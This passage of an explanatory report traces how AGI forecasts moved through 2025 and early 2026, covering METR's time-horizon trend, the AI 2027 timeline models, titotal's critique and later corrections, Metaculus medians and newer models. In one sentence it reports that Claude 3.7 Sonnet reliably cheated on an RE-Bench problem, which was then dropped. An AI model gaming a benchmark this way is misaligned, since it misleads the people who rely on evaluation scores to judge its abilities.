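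METR's date of late 2029 is very close to the Metaculus median of mid-2030, but its range is much narrower. METR's 80% range covered little more than two years, while the middle half of the Metaculus forecast covered more than 12. METR's range is narrow because it leaves out the possibility that the trend changes or doesn't apply to real work, which the researchers said accounted for most of their uncertainty. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter summary of the study, they were fairly confident only that horizons double between one and four times a year. With those rates, the formula puts a one-month horizon anywhere from December 2026 to June 2032.

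### What the extrapolation leaves out

Nobody knows which horizon would count as AGI. METR chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful, and partly because it is enough time for work such as founding a startup or writing a large application. Its forecast is for month-long software tasks, which the researchers distinguish from an AGI that can do a month of any kind of work. When the study appeared at the NeurIPS conference, its title had changed to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

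Human performance does not help set the threshold. According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the people in METR's experiments had a measured horizon of only about an hour because they tended to give up on hard tasks. In ordinary life, people finish projects that take years. An AGI that could do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the trend must become faster than exponential if AGI ever arrives, and the *AI 2027* forecast includes that possibility.

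A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from METR's data that AI agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about 14 months, or two doublings, after they reach 50%. This holds only if the 50% and 80% time horizons keep growing at the same rate, as they had until then.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, need little background knowledge, and involve no other people or AI agents. To check how much this matters, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Each extra point went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected for the task's length. But success rates on tasks under an hour had risen by about 40 points since the start of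 2023 for both the tidier and the messier tasks. That is good evidence that messiness delays progress without stopping it, but only within the range METR tested. No task scored above 8, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR also tested AI models on five real problems from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the employees who maintained the code. The models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict, so an AI with a one-hour horizon is comparable to a skilled newcomer working for an hour. An employee who knows the code might do the same work in 3 to 12 minutes. In one case, maintainers needed less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. If AGI has to match experienced staff, this gap adds 16 to 29 months at the long-run rate. Five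 problems are too few to show whether the gap is shrinking.

A separate check on SWE-bench Verified gave an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days. METR did not take this as proof of faster progress, because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for easy problems. Four problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Such errors make older models look weaker than they were, which exaggerates the growth since.

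*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's original data, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6 minutes in early 2024, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29 minutes that autumn. Much of the rapid growth of 2024 therefore took place in the range where doublings were easy. This weakens the case for extending the 104-day trend, although it can't explain the further rise to 59 minutes.

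The extrapolation also leaves out compute. Developers had increased the compute used to train the leading language models at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and METR was unsure whether they could increase it by many more factors of ten within five years. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend still relies, as compute-centric modellers do, on compute continuing to grow or on better algorithms making up for slower growth.

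Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat. They thought training models to act over many steps would probably speed it up, but acknowledged that the gains of 2024 might have been a one-off. They also expected AI to automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. At seven months per doubling, a one-hour horizon becomes 20 hours in August 2027, three doublings short of a work-month. They therefore expected growth to speed up before horizons reached a work-month.

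## April to July 2025: the AI 2027 timeline models and their correction

The *AI 2027* team accounted for the speed-up from AI automating AI research, which METR's dates had left out. The team published its scenario in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's study, with several supplements explaining its numbers. One supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also contributed forecasts.

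### The story came before the model

Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that he wrote the first draft of the AI 2027 story in early 2024. Around that time the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 for AGI, mostly for intuitive reasons. He thought AI systems were very good at almost everything except long tasks, which require noticing mistakes and changing plans, and developers had done little training on them. He also knew of no benchmark that looked likely to remain unbeaten after 2027.

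Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time the team published, and the blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, later put it at 2028. The team left the story in 2027 because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely year. He also said that the team used the timeline model mainly to explain its reasoning, and that the model had little influence on the story's dates. The model therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence for 2027.

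A forecast's most likely year, its mode, comes before its median when it has a long tail of late dates. One of Lifland's April 2025 forecasts had a mode of 2026 and a median of August 2027, with a 10% chance of a date after 2039. After allowing for what their models left out, Lifland and Jurkovic each put at least half of the probability after 2027.

The models use a demanding definition of a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. People can still decide what to research. The models also assume that no war, pandemic, supply-chain failure or deliberate slowdown delays AI development.

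### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two models, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic used the 80% horizon and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. For most other inputs, they gave the simulation a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
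|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of slower-than-exponential growth | 10% | 10% |
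| Extra time to make the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Required horizons are measured in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours. The doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the much shorter doubling times from 2024 and from SWE-bench Verified.

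The two forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Lifland first guessed that an AI would need to handle projects that would take the best engineers six months. He then raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a measured horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI might therefore outperform engineers at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

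Ten years is 20,000 working hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, which takes about 16.3 doublings. With exponential growth, each one takes 4.5 months, for a total of 73 months. With superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and the next about 3.65. The total for n doublings is:

months needed = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

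For 16.3 doublings, that comes to 37 months. The second row below uses the same calculation for Jurkovic's shorter horizon. All dates are measured from March 2025 and leave out the other adjustments.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, to April 2031 | 37 months, to April 2028 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months, to December 2028 | 29 months, to August 2027 |

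Lifland's required horizon is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With exponential growth this delays his date by over two years, but with superexponential growth the delay is only about eight months, because the last doublings take very little time. The choice of curve alone moves Lifland's date by three years.

On AXRP, Lifland explained why he had given the two curves nearly equal weights. He thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he wasn't sure there was much empirical support for that, and other people seemed to disagree.

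Both of Lifland's dates in the table are later than August 2027, his median from the full model, mainly because the full model includes AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms supply half of AI progress and extra compute the other half. AI was already making algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast (Jurkovic's figure was 5.5). Between those two points, the multiplier rises as AI improves.

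In a rough calculation with Lifland's middle values, the speed-up cuts the total wait nearly in half. The exponential path then ends in mid-2028 and the superexponential path in late 2026, and his median falls between them. Because of the speed-up, even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, benchmarks and gaps, because it explicitly accounts for the differences between test tasks and an engineer's job. It starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic kept five of the seven problems, dropping one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

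Saturation means a score of 1.5, which the forecasters thought was roughly what the best human could achieve with eight hours for each problem. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 during 2026. The simulation instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose after looking at the curve, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

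An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from a superhuman coder. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps in order and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Closing each gap reaches a milestone that includes all the earlier ones, so the total time is the sum of these estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
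|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Well-specified coding projects of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Large changes in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
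| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Close gaps that nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

These are median estimates in months, so the simple totals are only a rough guide. Most of the ranges are very wide. Lifland's range for the feedback gap, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months. In the simulation, if one gap is large, the others probably are too.

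AI assistance then shortens the wait, as in time-horizon extension. Two other adjustments lengthen the wait in the slower runs. Compute grows half as fast from 2029, when companies may struggle to keep increasing their investment, and human research effort grows more slowly after about 2028.

The April 2025 results were as follows, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
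|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension (within-model) | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps (within-model) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Why FutureSearch's dates were later

FutureSearch used the same method as Lifland and the same range for RE-Bench, but its median was about three years later. It gave the shortest of the three estimates for the time-horizon gap, where the forecasters had the most data, so the disagreement wasn't about METR's trend. Its estimates for the other gaps add up to 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland and about 17 for Jurkovic.

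Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch said the biggest disagreement was about feedback loops. Developers train today's systems with feedback from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests. Schwarz doubted that skills learned this way would carry over to vaguely defined projects. He argued that if a task takes a person six months, developing an AI to do it is unlikely to take much less, because researchers may need that long to produce examples or check the results.

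Lifland was more optimistic because a long, well-specified project already contains many vague subtasks. He guessed that removing feedback from RE-Bench would add 1 to 18 months, then multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even vaguer. He kept only 10% to 50% of the result because reaching the earlier milestones would already have closed much of this gap. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and the result of about 0.8 to 45 months seemed right to him.

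Jurkovic's figure is harder to follow. His estimate from RE-Bench implied 6 to 12 months, and METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks suggested 7 or 15 months, depending on task length. But he entered a range of 0.5 to 18 months, stretching the low end to allow for doubt. The model takes the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, so this shortened the median gap to 3 months.

The other large differences were similar. Lifland and Jurkovic treated bigger codebases as a couple more doublings of difficulty. FutureSearch thought changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase was a different sort of problem, which might require artificial training examples that are slow to produce. It expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas the *AI 2027* team started from an Epoch AI estimate of about fiftyfold. FutureSearch also left more time for unknown problems. Schwarz's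 main candidate was teamwork, since AI agents would have to agree on an approach, divide up the work and combine the results.

Schwarz described FutureSearch's forecast as "fairly in-line with similar crowd forecasts". Its median dates for a superhuman coder were January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered. Metaculus forecasters had put general AI at July 2032 when asked in 2024, and at about mid-2030 in February 2025. However, Schwarz noted that a superhuman coder isn't AGI. If it arrives before AGI, as in *AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecast implied a later AGI date than the Metaculus crowd expected in early 2025.

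The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave medians from 2027 to 2032 depending on who estimated its inputs, and nobody had data that could settle most of those inputs. FutureSearch's later date has no better support than the earlier ones. In December 2025, the *AI 2027* team added a disclaimer to the forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The curve that reaches infinity

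The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, on 19 June 2025, after working through the code and checking the findings with Lifland. titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve.

In the formula for that curve, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a finite time:

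4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Neither the starting horizon nor the required one appears in the result. The same relationship gives the horizon after t months:

time horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. After that the bracket is negative, so the formula no longer gives a real number. titotal accepted that such a curve could still work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted strong reasons for choosing it.

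Even an absurdly short starting horizon barely changes the superexponential forecast. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's ten-year requirement would be 52 doublings away instead of 16, but the superexponential curve would still get there in just under 45 months, only eight months later than before. According to titotal, a Reddit user tried this starting point in the simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. It moved at all because the simulation also includes exponential and slower growth, which do depend on the starting point.

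titotal also showed that METR's data could not identify the right curve. A superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time fits the data closely and reaches infinity by 2030. Another faster-than-exponential curve fits about as well but has a horizon of only a few months by then. With 11 data points, the choice between them depends on what a forecaster already believes about long tasks.

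Lifland and Jurkovic believed that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because one-month and two-month tasks need the same planning skills. titotal doubted that this holds for AI. An amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long jobs to learn from.

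Another test was to run the model backwards. AI cannot have helped researchers much in 2022, so the research multiplier for that year should be close to 1. The model gave about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down.

The presentation also had problems. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The original version of the graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve appear to fit better. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model's typical results.

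### The team's replies

The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered more fully in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. On the nanosecond example, the team argued that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By a rough calculation, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

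That is a good answer to the example, but the date still depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. At 5%, Lifland's 37 months would become 51, and at 15% they would become 28. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so its ranges included no uncertainty about this number.

Lifland later tried to check the curve's shape against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings of the horizon would be before looking at what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He expected the speedup to become substantial only once tasks take weeks or months. After trying several alternatives, he kept the same type of curve because he found nothing better that was equally simple. When AXRP's host asked why the horizon should become infinite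 in 2027 instead of, say, 2053, Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

The team defended superexponential growth more strongly than it had in April, relying on Kwa and colleagues' point that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted this argument in an April footnote because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, regardless of how well people do, so an AI could beat every engineer and still fail at most very long tasks.

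Lifland later answered with the example of engineers fast enough to attempt a task 100 times while an ordinary engineer attempts it once. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the engineers could tell when one had worked, they would succeed 87% of the time. A sufficiently fast and capable AI might therefore succeed more than 80% of the time on tasks of any length. This argument supports an infinite horizon eventually, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether growth speeds up at one hour, one month or ten years.

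titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a poorly supported model. The team replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from another reader, praises the technical work but calls titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. Even so, a model can be worth consulting without counting for much as independent support for a date.

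### How the corrections moved the dates

Lifland had revised both models in May, before the critique appeared, mainly in response to suggestions from Peter Johnson, another outside critic. The new versions moved his medians to 2029 and 2030.

| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | March 2030 |

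The largest change was to how the models related research effort to software progress. Lifland now assumed, as Davidson had, that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. This alone added 13 months to the time-horizon extension model's forecast and eight months to the benchmarks and gaps model's forecast.

Lifland also made superexponential growth start later in many runs. Only a quarter of runs were superexponential from the beginning, and the chance of becoming so increased as horizons got longer. This moved the time-horizon extension model's forecast five months later and the benchmarks and gaps model's forecast about one month earlier. titotal objected that around 90% of runs would now become superexponential at some point, and that recent progress could no longer justify an acceleration that hadn't started yet. Lifland justified the change by arguing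 that the argument about planning skills is stronger for longer tasks.

The impossible multiplier for 2022 came from a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed that AI provides, the part above 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, this gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Overstating the speedup in this way made the median about nine months earlier. With the bug fixed, the multiplier never falls below 1, and the superexponential curve also matches past time horizons much better. The team admitted that the match was luck, since nobody had tested the model against past data before publication.

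Together, the corrections moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Almost all of the shift in the median came from improving the model and fixing the code, not from new evidence about AI. The new median is close to the Metaculus median of about mid-2030 for general AI, although that is a different milestone.

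The corrections cast less doubt on 2027 itself than on the model's ability to predict the arrival of a superhuman coder to within a year or two. After the May changes, 2027 was still the most likely single year under the time-horizon-extension method and roughly tied with 2028 under the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

In December 2025, when the team replaced both models, Lifland also acknowledged that his estimate of 6.9 months for the cost-and-speed gap was a mistake. The corrected calculation gives about nine months using RE-Bench data and about 22 months using Epoch AI's.

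## August to December 2025: crowd and model dates both move later

While the *AI 2027* team was correcting its models, the Metaculus crowd was also moving its AGI dates later. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) moved from July 2032 on 9 August 2025 to June 2033 by the end of October. The weak AGI date, on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), moved from April 2027 at the end of August to November 2027 by mid-November. The brackets below give quartiles where the saved copies include them.

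| Date in 2025 | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | Not shown |
| 9 August | Not shown | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 31 August | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | Not shown |
| 20 October or earlier | May 2027 (January 2026 to July 2030) | October 2033 |
| 30 October | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
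| 16 November | November 2027 | Not shown |

Part of this shift only reflects the passage of time. The August and late October readings for general AI were 12 weeks apart, so a crowd that always expected AGI in seven years would have moved its date 12 weeks later. The median moved 11 months later, so the expected wait grew by about eight months. The upper quartile moved three and a half years later.

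The passage of time can explain the later weak AGI date, even if forecasters didn't lower their opinion of AI. In early March the crowd gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, and it didn't arrive. Removing that 25% from the March forecast and changing nothing else moves the median from October 2026 to around the end of 2027, close to the crowd's November median. The same correction explains much less of the change in the general AI date, because in February the lower quartile for that question was still almost two years away.

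The rise wasn't steady either. Over the summer, the weak AGI date moved slightly earlier, from 2 May 2027 in July, according to Metaculus, to 19 April. The October copy from Metaculus puts general AI at October 2033, four months later than the reading at the end of that month, and weak AGI still in May 2027. If the copy was stored on 20 October, as its date indicates, the weak AGI median then rose by five months in ten days. A few dozen new forecasts could cause that under Metaculus's weighting.

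The question page does little to explain the change. Anthony's weak AGI question had a panel where users voted on what would bring the date forward or push it back. A Chinese war over Taiwan led with 27 votes (for an earlier date), followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna with 22. Reliable AI agents had one vote, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid had none. The page also showed that forecasters now expected superintelligence 33 months after weak AGI, down from 42 in the older copy. That would be July 2030, about three years before the same site's date for general AI. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, but their answers don't suggest that forecasters across the site had stopped expecting fast progress.

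Manifold's prices are less informative about these months. Its thinly traded market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, had an expected year of 2036 in both April and December 2025, but the unchanged price may only mean that nobody traded. At the end of December the AI Futures Project cited a combined Metaculus and Manifold forecast with a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That forecast is compatible with the June 2033 date for general AI if, like the public dashboard, it also includes easier milestones such as weak AGI.

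### Why the mood changed

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. The forecast was earliest in February, at about mid-2030, and then moved back by more than three years. It ended up later than it had been in 2024, before o3.

Its explanation starts with reasoning models, which OpenAI and others had trained on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Many people expected the skill to carry over to messier work, as the skill from earlier training in following instructions had. But the models that got much better at mathematics still could not book a flight or organise an event.

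The gains also looked harder to repeat. 80,000 Hours attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but there aren't enough chips in the world to go to ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use. Some agents with long time horizons already cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. Training reasoning models was also inefficient, since a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who analyses AI trends, estimated that this kind of training might use compute a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text.

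These are reasons to expect slower progress in 2026 and 2027, but measured progress in 2025 hadn't slowed. 80,000 Hours cites Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It isn't confident in its explanation, because AI companies have repeatedly exhausted one way of using more compute and then found another. Nobody surveyed the Metaculus forecasters about their reasons, so it is a plausible guess that these arguments affected the median.

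### Lifland's forecasts, 2021 to 2026

Eli Lifland recorded his reasons. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median dates for AGI, which he now defines as TED-AI. The 2021 entry is for transformative AI instead.

| When he made the forecast | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates |
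| July 2022 | 2050 | He and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the time he spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he had guessed |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished *AI 2027* models |
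| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model, with his own adjustments |

Kokotajlo's forecast and the Metaculus forecast both moved later in the second half of 2025, but his reasons were mostly about how to build a model. His team's own models have contributed to every change in his forecast since December 2024, both earlier and later. His median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 the following January. In November he wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

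### METR's trial with experienced developers

"Downlift" almost certainly refers to a result METR published in July 2025 suggesting that AI tools were slowing programmers down. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

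The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where METR allowed AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result matters for AGI dates because the feedback loop in Lifland's models starts from a lower base if the current speed-up is smaller than people think. But the trial can't be used to estimate the speed-up at AI companies. Its sixteen developers worked on code they knew very well, which is close to the hardest case for an AI assistant, and they used tools from early 2025. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is the more durable finding. The AI Futures Project cites this gap alongside a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity.

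METR's later data point weakly the other way. In February 2026 it reported on a follow-up begun in August 2025. Developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. Many developers refused to do tasks without AI, or held back the ones where they most wanted its help, so the follow-up probably missed some of the largest gains. METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had in early 2025.

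### How the AI Futures Model dates an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025. It replaced both *AI 2027* timeline models with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. The first stage ends when an AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC), meaning it can do as much coding for a present-day AI company as all the company's human coders would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. This standard is easier to meet than the one for a superhuman coder (SC), which must also be far faster than the best engineer.

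The calculation starts from METR's time-horizon trend, but measures progress along it in effective compute instead of years. Each doubling of the horizon has taken a certain increase in effective compute. The modellers guess what horizon an AC would need, count the remaining doublings, and add up the effective compute those doublings require. METR's trend thus sets the requirement, as the human brain did in Davidson's model. The arrival date of AC then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

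That growth can slow if AI companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment or hiring, so in the model, compute and staff grow more slowly in later years. It can also slow because software improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

AI assistance with coding speeds up AI research through a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's model. But ten times as much parallel coding labour counts as only about three times as much speed, because coders get in each other's way and some steps have to wait for others. Faster coding also helps little if there aren't enough chips to run the experiments promptly.

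The modellers also let each doubling of the horizon take less effective compute than the one before. This is the superexponential assumption from *AI 2027*, and they defend it with the same argument about an infinite horizon.

### Where the extra years came from

With every input at Lifland's middle value, the new model gives December 2031 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The *AI 2027* time-horizon model, run the same way, gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference between the new model's date and the superexponential version's.

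| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The authors say that these improvements in modelling changed their views more than new empirical evidence did. Their breakdown supports this. Its only new data is that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than they expected, which accounts for 0.6 of the five years. That figure excludes the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025.

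The comparison also starts from the uncorrected April model. The two-year item for AI assistance combines diminishing returns to software research, which the April model did not properly account for, with a reduced speed-up from AI in the years before the superhuman coder. The programming bug explains about half of that reduction, and Lifland's corrected median of November 2029 already accounted for the bug. The new model's date is two or three years later than that corrected median.

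Most of the delay came from the authors accounting for facts that were already true in April, such as the need for chips to run experiments, so it should not be read as a measurement of AI slowing down. The correction makes the new date more credible than the old one, but it also shows how far an omission can move such a date, and the authors do not claim to have found every omission.

### What Lifland and Kokotajlo believed about AC

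With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. He chose a later date than the model's mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model assumed. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, and he now thought his adjusted date of 2030 for a superhuman coder had been better than the models' dates.

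He adjusted the model's TED-AI date in the opposite direction. In January 2026 he forecast TED-AI for the start of 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's date, because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design or automates the wider economy.

Kokotajlo kept his model's median of about 2029 for AC and widened the range on both sides. He intuitively favoured an earlier date but suspected that his intuition was wrong. He also considered a much cruder method, extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. He gave this method some weight, but less than the model, because every earlier technology boom levelled off well before that point.

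In his own tests, the date for AC depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth alone moved it five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months or so, as they recently had, the date was 2030. He was inclined to reject that assumption because AI companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and they couldn't keep up that pace once it made up most of their training compute.

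He was also uneasy about relying so heavily on METR's trend, since nobody knows whether an AC needs a horizon of one month or a hundred years. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, but that would have required a good trial every six months for the past few years, and METR's July result provided only one data point.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon study, thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. In February 2026 he published a smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons.

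Kwa's main complaint was about the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing that parameter alone could move the larger model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. Titotal had found the same weakness in *AI 2027*. Kwa doubted that more data would fix it, because a time horizon is too loosely defined to give a precise estimate of the parameter.

Kwa's model has two equations. The first describes how fast software improves:

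growth rate of software = (human labour / (1 − f))^α × compute^ζ × software^(−β)

Here f is the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, people move to the remaining share. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, respectively, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research output by only about 2.5.

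The second equation turns better AI into more automation:

f / (1 − f) = (effective compute / E)^v

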